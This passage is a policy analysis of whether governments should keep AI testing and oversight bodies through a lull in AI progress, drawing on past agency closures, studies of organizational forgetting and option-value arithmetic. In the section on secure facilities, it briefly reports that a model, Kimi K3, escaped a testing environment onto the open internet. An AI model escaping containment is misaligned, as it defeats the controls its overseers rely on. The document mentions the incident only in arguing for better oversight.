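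The testers' skills might survive, because many of them would go to AI companies or to private firms that evaluate models and keep in practice there. A government would mostly lose informal knowledge, such as which engineer at a company to call when a test goes wrong, or why the team gave up on an approach two years earlier.

### What a government can reverse in a day

A president can sign an executive order in an afternoon, but restoring its effects often takes much longer. The lapsed reporting rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is one example.

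President Biden's order of October 2023 called for the reports. BIS proposed the rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new president could issue the same order on the first day in office, but the rule would again need drafting, public comment and a final version. Officials could save time by reusing the old text. They might not be able to recover the information companies would have reported in the meantime, though some companies may have kept the underlying test records.

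Funding falls somewhere in the middle. A legislature can restore a budget line in a single vote, but in the US that vote normally waits for the yearly budget, and the $20 million ceiling shows how procedure can limit even popular increases. The main risk is that an official sees how easily the line could be restored and concludes that the decision is reversible, even though hiring would only begin once the money was back.

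Testing agreements would also be simple to restore formally, because the US centre's agreements are voluntary and a new one needs little more than two signatures. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section on the centre's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, but there is no sign that this ended the testing. However, a company that shares an unreleased model has to trust the government to keep its secrets and use the results fairly, and that trust depends on experience. OpenAI has publicly asked for a stronger centre, which suggests that at least one company still has that trust.

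The centre has never had statutory powers, and no company has a legal duty to follow its advice. If Congress passed a law giving it such powers and later repealed it, they would also be hard to restore, because supporters would have to get a new bill through the same process that has held up the Senate proposal since 2024.

A company can change its voluntary commitments faster than a legislature can change a law. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

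The pledge was a restriction Anthropic had placed on itself. The same rewrite introduced regular risk reports, which are closer to oversight capacity because they let outsiders examine what the company is doing. Anthropic could reinstate the pledge tomorrow, but people would now have reason to doubt that it would hold under commercial pressure, and it was useful mainly because they had expected it to.

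A government also has no say over whether a company restores a promise or a disbanded safety team. If an official closes a public testing body and relies on a company's own team, the option to use that testing passes from the government to the company. The Associated Press makes a similar point about the private evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting, since the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

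### The ratings

The ratings below describe a body like the American or British one. "No evidence found" means the figure is unknown, and an official should not read it as zero.

| Part of oversight | Cost of restoring | Rebuilding time | Lost for good | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | No evidence found | About 13 months from announcement to first published tests, in both countries | Informal knowledge, and people who will not return | Hard | EA Crux Project for the US; British government announcements |
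| Testing agreements | Probably small | About 10 months in the US, from announcement to first signatures | Some trust; the chance to test models before their release | Moderate | EA Crux Project |
| Secure facilities | No evidence found | No evidence found | Probably little, if other agencies keep theirs | Unrated | No evidence found |
| Reporting duties | Mostly officials' time | Nearly 11 months to reach a proposal; the final rule never came | Some reports for the missing period | Hard | Dates of the 2023 order and the 2024 proposal |
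| Legal powers | Mostly legislators' time | A day for an order; more than two years so far for the Senate bill | Uses of the power in the meantime | Easy for orders, hard for statutes | MeriTalk |
| Published data series | No evidence found | About a month per assessment, once a body is working | Results for models that companies have withdrawn | Easy for open models, hard for closed ones | NIST (2026) |
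| Company safety teams | No evidence found | No evidence found | Depends on the company | Unrated | No evidence found |
| Company commitments | Almost nothing | A day for the wording; no evidence found for credibility | Some of the public's confidence | Easy on paper, otherwise unrated | Semafor's report on Anthropic |

Data series get a split rating because companies release their models in different ways. NIST's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a chart that tracks the most capable American and Chinese models over time on one scale. To extend the chart, NIST has to test each new leading model. If it stopped for two years, a successor could still fill in most of the Chinese side, because developers such as Z.ai publish their models' weights and anyone with a copy can run them later. Most leading American models run only on their developers' servers. Once a developer retires one, nobody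 outside the company can test it, so the gap in the chart would remain unless the company agreed to bring the model back.

Classified records would reduce this loss because a later government could declassify them. Trump's June 2026 order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The results would cover only part of what the centre measures, and the head of the NSA decides when to share them with developers and researchers.

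Other agencies may also make secure facilities easier to replace. The centre's mandate is for unclassified testing, and the Department of Energy already has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A successor to the centre might be able to borrow space from the department. But sharing a building is not enough if its systems are badly isolated. Khanna's letter describes how Kimi K3, a Chinese model, escaped from a testing environment onto the open internet in August 2026.

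### Why months may matter more than money

Closing the US centre would save about $10 million a year, which is very little for the federal government. The larger risk is having no working body if AI progress speeds up again. That gap would last longer than the rebuilding, because somebody first has to notice the change and the government has to decide to act. In a hypothetical case where noticing takes four months, deciding two and rebuilding thirteen, the government would be without its own tests for nineteen months.

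An existing body can respond much faster. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the US centre published its assessment 31 days later. By August 14 the company had released the next version, GLM-5.3. If that interval were typical, a nineteen-month gap would cover nine new versions, but a single interval from one company is weak evidence of the general pace.

Khanna's letter mentions an estimate that Chinese models are only three to six months behind the leading American ones. If that is roughly right, a dangerous ability that first appeared in an American model could turn up in a freely downloadable Chinese one well before a closed testing body reopened. A government can ask an American company to withdraw a model from its servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

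The June order also asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A standing team can do useful work in that time, but a government that has closed its testing body would probably need about a year to hire a new one.

The right comparison is between the time needed to rebuild an oversight body and the pace of AI after a plateau ends, because the government would want the body back only if progress had resumed. A year's delay would do little harm if the plateau lasted and models kept changing slowly. But nobody will know the later pace when an official decides whether to wind the body down, and the slow months before that decision are a poor guide to it.

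## What earlier closures of public capacity show about rebuilding

The estimate that setting up an AI testing body takes about thirteen months comes from two governments that had never had one. There is no clear case of a government closing such a body and later reopening it, so the evidence on reopening has to come from other kinds of public work and from factories, where economists have tried to measure how quickly know-how fades once production stops.

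### Congress's technology advisers

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give its members nonpartisan advice on science and technology. By early 1995 the office had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million and produced around 50 publications a year, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. It closed on September 29, 1995.

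Congress was trying to save money when it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). AIP (1995) reported in June of that year that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the fiscal 1996 legislative budget, although OTA accounted for less than 1% of that budget. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also links the decision to a political pledge to cut legislative staff. It points out that Congress never repealed the law authorizing OTA, so the office still exists on paper and Congress could revive it through a spending bill. Writing the US testing centre into law would therefore not protect it if Congress stopped funding it.

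Some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) eventually resumed elsewhere. Congress had its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), try out technology assessments starting in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006). The GAO produced 16 of them between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140, according to Sargent's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). A partial replacement therefore started seven years after OTA closed and got its own office after about 24 years. Even at its planned size, that office would have had fewer people than OTA.

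Those 24 years show how long a government can take to decide that it wants something back. Congress was not trying to rebuild for most of that time, so the period doesn't measure how long rebuilding takes. The hypothetical nineteen-month gap in AI testing included two months for the decision to rebuild, which could be far too optimistic.

The partial replacement also made a full restoration less likely. In 2018, Congress ordered a study of its science advice. The National Academy of Public Administration carried out the study but did not evaluate bringing OTA back because, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had been building up the GAO's ability to do this work since 2002. The academy recommended strengthening the existing agencies and adding a small advisory office.

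It is hard to judge whether the GAO's work was an adequate substitute. *The OTA Legacy*, the Office of Technology Assessment's own closing account, describes the GAO as mainly an evaluator of existing programmes and the Congressional Research Service as a source of quick information, while OTA did deeper and more technical analysis. This is plausible, but it comes from people who were losing their jobs. Congress may have left the office closed because it did not miss it much.

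### Fogbank

The W76, a nuclear warhead on the US Navy's Trident missiles, contains a classified material codenamed Fogbank. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and demolished the plant in the 1990s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set out to refurbish the W76, it needed a new plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper.

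NNSA also needed to work out how to make the material, Fogbank. Fox News quoted the auditors' finding that NNSA "had kept few records of the process" and that almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. The GAO reported in 2009 that the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was not ready until September 2008, and that NNSA had spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems.

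The year is how far NNSA overran its own schedule, and the $69 million is on top of whatever it had already planned to spend. An official estimating the time and cost of rebuilding should treat both as minimums.

People disagree about how much of the trouble came from lost knowledge. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA wrote that the retirement of many experienced staff after the decision to close the plant had complicated the work, but that such difficulties were normal for a complex new production line. The Center itself read the GAO report as evidence of bad management, and disputed a journalist's reading of it as proof that expertise was disappearing. The Arms Control Association lists an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight among the causes.

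The two explanations are fairly compatible. NNSA had a plan for dealing with the risk and failed to follow it, which is a management failure. But the managers were also setting a timetable for a process that almost nobody left in the agency had carried out, so their underestimate isn't surprising. A government reopening an AI testing body after several years could have the same problem.

NNSA eventually recovered the capacity. It wrote that it had solved all the production problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

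### The White House pandemic office

In 2018 the White House merged the National Security Council's directorate for global health security and biodefense, which prepared for pandemics, into a larger office. Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, argued in March 2020 that losing it had slowed the government's response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged office, replied that its experts had continued the same work. President Biden re-created the directorate when he took office in January 2021, and Cameron returned to lead it.

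This closure was administratively easy to reverse. Reopening the directorate took a presidential decision and some appointments, and the founding head was willing to come back. The directorate was a small coordinating office that relied on experts in other agencies, which had stayed open, so it had far less to rebuild than a testing body would.

Yet the directorate came back about a year after the pandemic began. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, also let funding run out in 2019 for PREDICT, a programme that looked for animal viruses capable of infecting people. It is very hard to say whether either would have made much difference to the pandemic. But a new directorate or virus programme in 2021 could not help in the early months of 2020, however easily the government set it up.

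### Which closures people write about

These cases are not a fair sample, because auditors don't usually investigate closures that cause no trouble, and journalists don't write about them. Fogbank became an embarrassment because the Navy still wanted the warhead. If the Navy had retired the W76 instead, nobody would have tried to make Fogbank again, and closing the plant would have saved money without attracting notice. Few members of the public had heard of the pandemic directorate until there was a pandemic.

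An official therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often governments regret closures. That would require a list of all closures, including the many now forgotten. The cases are better evidence of what happens once a government wants a capacity back, though they probably overrepresent difficult rebuilds, since an agency that rehired its former staff in six weeks would not have prompted a GAO investigation.

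The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is hard to interpret. Nobody has reversed it, which could mean either that the capacity was unnecessary or that restoring it was too hard.

### How economists measure forgetting

Factories avoid part of this problem, because they keep production records whether or not anyone regrets a shutdown. Researchers start with the learning curve, the common finding that each additional ship or aircraft takes less labour than the one before. They write it as:

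labour per ship = a × K^(−b)

K is the yard's accumulated experience, a is the labour that the first ship takes, and b describes how quickly the yard learns. In the simplest version, K is just the number of ships the yard has built, so it can only go up. To allow for forgetting, researchers let some of it drain away each month:

K next month = (1 − d) × K this month + ships finished this month

If the forgetting rate, d, is zero, a yard that stops for a year can resume exactly where it left off. Researchers estimate d by finding the value that best fits the actual labour hours, and the evidence comes mostly from periods when output fell and then recovered. If ships took more labour after the slump than the simple learning curve predicts, the extra labour counts as forgetting in the model.

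Suppose a shipyard has built 100 ships, loses 5% of its experience each month, and closes for a year. It reopens with the experience of a yard that has built about 54. If each doubling of experience cuts labour by 20%, its next ship will take about 22% more labour than it would have before the closure. The increase is much smaller than the loss of experience because a yard learns most from its early ships. The same arithmetic means that the yard will recover much of the loss fairly quickly once it is building again.

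In the best-known early estimate, published in 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that American shipyards in the Second World War lost roughly 15% to 25% of their know-how each month. That range comes second-hand from *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut that quotes the writer César Hidalgo. In 2000 Lanier Benkard published a study of the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner whose output slumped in the 1970s and then picked up again. He estimated that Lockheed lost nearly 40% of its accumulated experience in a year, or about 4% a month.

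The same blog post says the economist Peter Thompson later estimated that shipyards lost 3% to 6% of their knowledge a month. It adds that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6% a month, but at 3% it would take nearly two years. Thompson's own summary of his results gives an even lower rate.

| Estimate | Lost per month | Left after a year's closure |
|---|---|---|
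| Argote, Beckman and Epple, wartime ships | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Benkard, Lockheed L-1011 | About 4% | About 61% |
| Thompson, wartime ships, as kingcnut reports it | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Thompson, wartime ships, in his own summary | Possibly zero | Possibly all of it |

### Why the later estimates are lower

The method attributes any unexplained rise in labour to forgetting, so it will overstate forgetting if something else also raised labour. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used US National Archives records detailed enough to account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design will slow down even if it has forgotten nothing. He estimated forgetting rates that were much smaller than previous researchers had reported and "may well be zero".

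The yards may also have had less knowledge to lose than people thought. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of the yards' learning changed once he included their investment in new equipment, and that they had gained some of their speed by building worse ships. Gains from equipment aren't lost through forgetting when a yard closes, although the equipment may be sold.

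The L-1011 results have faced a similar challenge. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski compared that aircraft with the McDonnell Douglas MD-80. Two of them had worked as economists at the company in the 1980s. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports that they examined costs before and after labour strikes, during which supervisors and managers replaced the usual workers on the line. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to their usual level.

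The three economists then built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages, and aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may ask the manufacturer to take a replacement part from an unfinished plane. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without assuming organizational forgetting. The L-1011 test was weaker because Lockheed's data on parts shortages were unavailable, so the economists used a substitute measure.

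Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) claim only, in the published version of *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, that simpler explanations do at least as well, and they still call forgetting important. But the strikes are the clearest example here of an organization stopping its normal work and recovering with little loss. Because the strikes were temporary and the people who understood the whole process never left, they are better evidence about a short funding lapse than about a closure lasting years.

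Evidence from other industries is less reassuring. According to the University of Illinois, researchers studying suppliers to manufacturers found that quality improvements wore off over time, including those that came from working directly with the buyer. The researchers advise firms to return to a quality problem periodically after fixing it.

### Staff turnover and written procedures

Organizations can lose know-how because people get rusty or because they leave. David and Brachet's *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* separated the two effects in ambulance companies and found that staff turnover caused twice as much forgetting as the decay of individual skills. Closing a body and dismissing its staff causes the larger loss at once. Keeping the staff on the payroll with little to do limits the loss to the slower decay of their skills.

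Good procedures can protect an organization from some of this. Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, studied computing projects at 94 US federal agencies between 2015 and 2021. Staff departures delayed projects less where a chief information officer had central authority and where tasks followed a standard method. All of these agencies stayed open, so they still had staff to use the procedures, whereas in the Fogbank case NNSA had neither the people nor much of a written record.

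Records are often the easiest part of a closed agency to save. After the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, volunteers and former partners copied large numbers of its documents to other sites, but they could not keep its field offices running.

An AI testing body would be most useful in a rare emergency, so the closest comparison may be a study of how American states handled the 2021 COVID vaccination campaign. *Organizational Memory and Snap Back Performance in Public Agencies* (2025) used payroll data from 45 states and found that recent turnover in the state health department predicted performance better than the number of long-serving employees it had kept. It estimates that reducing turnover by one percentage point would cost about $1.6 billion in extra pay and bring $2.4 billion in benefits from fewer deaths.

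The comparison between states is a reason to doubt that a government could let most of its AI testers go and rely on two or three veterans to rebuild the team quickly, though it can't prove that turnover caused the worse results.

### How far AI testing resembles a factory

The shipyard rates should not go straight into a calculation about AI oversight. A shipyard employs thousands of people and loses a few at a time, while an AI testing body may have only a few dozen technical staff and depend on two of them for a whole line of testing. If those two leave, the body could lose almost all of its capacity for that testing, or almost none if they stay in touch and agree to return.

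A closed testing body should be easier to restore than a weapons plant. Equipment matters less than it did for Fogbank, because evaluators mostly need computing power, which a government can rent, and access to models, which it has to negotiate. Former evaluators can also keep in practice at other employers, while hardly anyone outside the weapons programme had a reason to make Fogbank.

The comparison with earlier closures is weakest on knowledge, because what an AI testing body needs to know keeps changing. An aircraft factory that reopens after a strike builds the same aircraft, but a testing body that reopens after two years of AI progress has different models to test. Many of its old tests will be too easy or will measure something that no longer matters. For example, chemistry questions reveal little about a model that can plan and order the steps of an experiment by itself. Even staff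 who remembered everything could have to start again on much of the work.

This loss also happens in a body that stays open, unless its staff keep testing new models and rewriting their methods. That weakens the case for keeping a team on the payroll with nothing to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a body's know-how is worth 100, that changes in AI make 40% of it obsolete each year, and that closing the body would lose 30% of the remainder as people scattered. After a year, an idle body would have 60 left and a closed one 42, so keeping it open would have saved 18. If AI had stood still, the figures would be 100 and 70, and keeping it open would have saved 30.

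Idle capacity keeps its value best during a real plateau in AI progress, when the government has least use for it. If the slowdown proves temporary, the idle team's methods will start to go out of date just as the government needs them. But its members would still have their security clearances and contacts at the companies, which could save months. They could also start writing new tests immediately, while a government that had closed its oversight body would still be advertising for staff.

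A team that had kept testing new models through the slow period would be much better prepared, since its methods would need only a small update. It would cost more to run than an idle team, and whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how likely progress is to resume.

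## Calculating the quasi-option value of keeping oversight

An official can calculate whether to keep funding an oversight body from its cost, a rough probability that rapid AI progress will resume, and an estimate of what the body would be worth if it did. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), the working paper behind the 2014 article on option values, sets out the method in a two-period model. Traeger's example is an irreversible change to an ecosystem. Here the irreversible act is dismantling the body, which means closing oversight capacity and leaving any restrictions as they are.

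### The two-period model

The official decides now whether to keep the oversight body or dismantle it. They can reconsider next year if they keep it, but dismantling it is permanent. They don't yet know whether rapid AI progress will resume. The example assumes they will know by next year, though real evidence will be less clear-cut.

What keeping the body is worth depends on what the official can do next year. Traeger distinguishes three cases:

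Vn(0) = u1(0) + E[u2(0, 0, θ)]

Vp(0) = u1(0) + max E[u2(0, x2, θ)]

Vl(0) = u1(0) + E[max u2(0, x2, θ)]

The 0 in Vn(0), Vp(0) and Vl(0) means keeping the body now, and a 1 would mean dismantling it. u1 is the net benefit in the first period. u2 is the net benefit afterwards, which depends on the choice made now, the choice made next year (x2, also 0 or 1) and the pace of AI progress (θ). E means the average over the possible futures, weighted by probability, and max means the better of next year's two choices.

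Vn(0) is the value of keeping the body when the choice is now or never, so keeping it is permanent. Vp(0) is the value when the official can postpone the decision but expects to learn nothing, and Vl(0) is the value when they can postpone it and will learn. The formulas for Vp(0) and Vl(0) differ only in the order of E and max. An official who learns nothing has to pick one action for all futures, so they pick the one with the higher average value, while an official who learns can pick the better action in each future.

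Two option values follow from these definitions:

QOV = Vl(0) − Vp(0)

SOV = Vp(0) − Vn(0)

QOV is the gain from learning. Simple option value (SOV) is the gain from being able to close the body later, assuming no new information arrives. Neither can be negative, because the official can ignore new information and can choose not to close the body.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses only the net present value (NPV) of dismantling, meaning its total gain over keeping the body for good, in today's money:

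NPV = Vn(1) − Vn(0)

It recommends dismantling whenever this is above zero. Traeger shows that an official who expects to learn should dismantle now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

The right-hand side adds up to Vl(0) − Vn(0), the amount the ordinary analysis leaves out of the value of keeping the body. The analysis omits nothing from the value of dismantling it, because the official has no further choices once the body is closed.

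### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and the unit is one year of the body's budget. Keeping the body costs 1 this year and another 6 over the following six years. There is a 25% chance that rapid progress resumes, in which case having the capacity over those six years is worth 20. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Dismantling the body is worth 0, and the example leaves out discounting.

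An official who sees the choice as now or never compares dismantling the body with running it for all seven years. Running it costs 7 and has an average benefit of 5, so Vn(0) is −2. The NPV of dismantling is 2, so under the ordinary rule the official would dismantle the body.

An official who can choose again next year but expects no news does slightly better. Next year the average benefit of 5 will still be less than the remaining cost of 6, so they would close the body then, having spent 1, which makes Vp(0) equal to −1.

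An official who will know next year whether progress has resumed can avoid spending the 6 if it hasn't. There is a 25% chance that it has, in which case they keep the body and gain 14 (20 minus 6). Otherwise they close the body and gain nothing more. The expected gain is 3.5, and subtracting this year's cost of 1 gives Vl(0) = 2.5.

SOV is therefore 1 and QOV is 3.5. Their sum, 4.5, is more than the NPV of 2, so the official should keep the body. Keeping it is worth more than dismantling it by 2.5 years of its budget.

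There is a three-in-four chance, though, that progress will not resume and the official will close the body a year later. Critics could then say that the year's budget was wasted, but keeping the body would still have been the right decision given what anyone knew at the time.

Separating QOV from SOV is useful when people disagree about the evidence. In this example, the case for keeping the body depends on learning. A sceptic who thinks that nobody will know more next year should set the QOV of 3.5 to zero. That leaves an SOV of 1 against an NPV of 2, so the sceptic is right to dismantle the body now.

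### Break-even points

Few officials would trust an exact probability of 25%, so it helps to know how low it could be before the answer changes. Keeping the body is worth 14 times the probability, minus 1, which is above zero if the probability is higher than 1/14, or about 7%. Under the ordinary rule, an official would keep the body only if the probability were above 35%. Between 7% and 35%, an official who ignores the chance to learn will close a body that is worth keeping.

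| Chance that rapid progress resumes | NPV of dismantling | SOV | QOV | QOV + SOV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 5 | 0.7 | 5.7 | Dismantle |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 1.4 | 5.4 | Keep |
| 25% | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Keep |
| 40% | −1 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Keep |

At 5%, QOV is positive but too small to pay for the year of waiting.

QOV rises with the probability only up to 30%, where it peaks at 4.2. It peaks there because next year's average benefit equals the remaining cost, so an official without news would have no reason to prefer keeping the body to closing it. If the probability were 90%, they would keep the body anyway, and the news would rarely change that decision.

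The other inputs have break-even points too. With the probability back at 25%, keeping the body is worthwhile as long as the capacity would be worth more than 10 when progress resumed, half the assumed figure. That margin is smaller than it sounds, since the government would have to act on its testers' findings for the capacity to be worth 20. The first year could also cost up to 3.5, instead of the assumed 1.

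Discounting matters less here, because it would have to cut the value of everything after this year by more than 70% to reverse the answer. It can matter more in other cases. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then returns either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. Waiting to learn the return before investing is better than investing now only if a benefit next period is worth more than two thirds of the same benefit today.

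### If a closed body can be rebuilt

In the example so far, a closed body never comes back. Suppose instead that the government could rebuild it if progress resumed, and would then secure part of the net gain of 14. Call that part R. Dismantling is now worth 25% of R instead of 0, because the government would rebuild only if progress resumed. Keeping the body is still worth 2.5, so it is the better choice only if R is less than 10.

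Traeger's rule no longer works here, because it requires dismantling to have the same value whether or not the official learns anything. If R were 12, dismantling would be worth 3 and be the better choice, yet the rule would still favor keeping the body, because 4.5 exceeds 2. The official should instead compare the full values of the two options, including learning and rebuilding in both.

R depends mainly on how long there is no working body. With the hypothetical nineteen-month gap used earlier, and benefits spread evenly over the six years, a government that rebuilt would miss 19 of the 72 months and secure about 10.3 of the 14. On those figures, closing the body is very slightly better, but they leave out the cost of setting it up again. If that cost were even a third of a year's budget, keeping the body would be better.

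The benefits probably wouldn't come evenly, because new abilities might do the most harm soon after they appeared, before anyone had learned to defend against them. If half of the benefit fell within the gap, a government that rebuilt would secure only about 5.6, and keeping the body would be the better choice, at 2.5 against 1.4. Better estimates of the gap, and of what could go wrong during it, would therefore improve this calculation more than better estimates of the body's running costs.

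### The Dixit-Pindyck value and why it differs

The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the value of an official's best choice when they can learn and act now or later, minus the value of their best choice when they must act now or never. In the example without rebuilding, the best choice with learning is to keep the body, worth 2.5, and the best now-or-never choice is to dismantle it, worth 0. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 2.5, compared with a QOV of 3.5.

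Fisher thought the two were the same. His proof, in a 1997 working paper published as a journal article in 2000, subtracts the value of the best choice without news from the value of the best choice with news. The first-period benefits appear in both expressions, so he cancelled them, which left the formula for QOV.

The cancellation works only if the official would wait in both cases. In the oversight example, an official who expects news keeps the body and pays 1 for the year, while an official who expects none closes it at once and pays nothing. Because the 1 appears on only one side, cancelling it gives 3.5 instead of 2.5.

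Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, corrected the proof and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into QOV and the value of postponing with no new information, which can be negative. In the oversight example, the postponement value is −1, the loss from a year's delay, so a QOV of 3.5 gives a Dixit-Pindyck value of 2.5. Fisher conceded the point the same year, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), a conference paper that expresses both values in terms of financial options.

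That paper includes an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 now and will sell for either 100 or 300 from next year on, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 173. QOV is 227 because it does not subtract the roughly 55 that the firm would lose by building a year late without any news.

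The two values sometimes coincide. In the oversight example, both are 3.6 when the chance of renewed progress is 40%, because the body would then pass the ordinary test and nobody gives anything up by waiting. But an official is unlikely to need either value if the body already passes the ordinary test.

The Dixit-Pindyck value is easier to use for a yes-or-no decision. The official should wait if it is above zero, and the ordinary rule gives the right answer if it is zero. Traeger recommends QOV and SOV for anyone who also wants to see where the gain comes from. That seems worth the extra step for AI oversight, since much of the argument will be about whether the evidence will improve.

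An analyst should never add the two together, because both contain the gain from learning. A total of 6 in the oversight example would count that gain twice, as would adding QOV to a Vl(0) of 2.5.

The term QOV can refer to two different values, and confusing them can lead to the wrong decision. The OECD's guidance defines QOV as the value of waiting minus the better of the two now-or-never choices, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value. The chapter cites Traeger's distinction between the two values but concludes that economists came to see them as the same. When the chance of renewed progress is 10%, the OECD formula gives 0.4. Adding the SOV of 4 makes 4.4, which is less than the NPV of 5, so an analyst who used the OECD's QOV in Traeger's rule would wrongly dismantle the oversight body.

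### How public bodies use option value

Governments have accepted the idea of option value more readily than they have calculated it. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, includes real options analysis among its methods for dealing with uncertainty. The OECD thinks the important question is whether allowing for delay and learning would change the decision, and that focusing on the size of QOV can be a mistake.

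Published estimates of quasi-option value are rare and don't agree on how much it matters. The OECD contrasts the modest effect in Costa Rica's forests with a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa. Researchers used the survey to estimate how much compensation people would need for having the improvement now instead of waiting a year and learning more about its value. It came to over 75% of what they were willing to pay for the improvement on average. But the sample is small, and the estimate reflects how people feel about committing themselves, which may differ from how a government should treat commitment.

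The fullest official debate over option value was about American offshore oil. The Department of the Interior does a detailed cost-benefit analysis before leasing parts of the seabed to drilling companies under five-year programmes. Livermore (2013), in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, argued that this analysis was incomplete because it treated each area as a choice between drilling now and never drilling. That leaves out the value of waiting to learn more about oil prices, extraction costs and environmental damage, and leads the government to lease too early.

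Livermore then argued the point in court for the Center for Sustainable Economy, an environmental group challenging the 2012–2017 programme. The group said the law required Interior to quantify the value of delay. The D.C. Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court that hears these challenges, agreed that delay has a real economic benefit, since drilling gets safer and cheaper and people learn more about the damage it does. It also noted that each day of waiting has a cost, because usable fuel stays in the ground.

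But the court did not require a figure. Interior had considered the value of delay in words, and partly for that reason had put off leasing in two Arctic seas until late in the programme. The group admitted that there was no established method for pricing that value in offshore leasing. The judges called their holding narrow and suggested that Interior might have acted irrationally if it had ignored a well-used method. In The Conversation's *Offshore drilling*, Livermore took some comfort from the ruling, which he thought rejected the "now-or-never fallacy" even though the leasing programme survived.

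The D.C. Circuit upheld a later programme in *Healthy Gulf* (2025), holding that the law requires reasoned decisions but not perfect analysis.

The court's reasons for not requiring a figure apply at least as strongly to AI. Interior would have had to forecast the pace of several technologies and value harms and benefits that nobody yet knew about. An official deciding on an AI testing body has to do both. The official would probably have no legal duty to consider delay at all, because the court was applying a statute that tells Interior to weigh the timing of its leases.

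The court also dismissed the group's complaints about environmental review as premature, because Interior had not yet issued any leases, and only a lease commits the seabed irreversibly. Closing an oversight body also happens in stages. A government can withdraw a plan to close one, though some staff may start looking for other jobs once the plan is published.

### When nobody can price the harm

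The figure of 20 in the worked example is the hardest to replace with a real one, because it stands for the harm that oversight would prevent and there is no accepted estimate of that harm. Gibson and Tang (2025) describe the same difficulty with AI regulation in a Harvard working paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They write that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly here because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and some of the possible harms are close to existential.

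Gibson and Tang consider several alternatives, including break-even analysis, which means working out how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs. They also suggest treating AI regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A government that took this approach would have to monitor how well its rules worked and be willing to reopen them. Gibson and Tang are writing about rules, but someone has to do the monitoring, and a government that had closed its oversight capacity would find it much harder to use its options to revise or expand.

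They also think that policymakers should err on the side of caution, given the possible harms. That is a separate argument from QOV.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) provides a starting figure for a break-even calculation. It put the total net present social value of the government's preferred regime at minus £351.1 million, in 2019 prices, so any benefits missing from that total would have to be worth at least £351.1 million for the regime to be worthwhile. The figure covers a whole regulatory regime, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a testing body.

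The official can apply the worked example to a real testing body's budget. In that example, with a 25% chance of renewed progress, the body broke even if its capacity was worth ten times its annual budget over the six years after progress resumed. The US testing centre receives about $10 million a year, so it would have to prevent about $100 million of harm over those years to break even. UK AISI, with a budget of roughly $85 million a year, would have to prevent about $850 million.

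The official can then ask how much the body would have to reduce the chance of a serious incident. This table uses real budgets and invented incident sizes.

| Harm from one incident | Reduction needed, US centre | Reduction needed, UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 percentage points | 85 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 1 percentage point | 8.5 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.1 percentage points | 0.85 percentage points |

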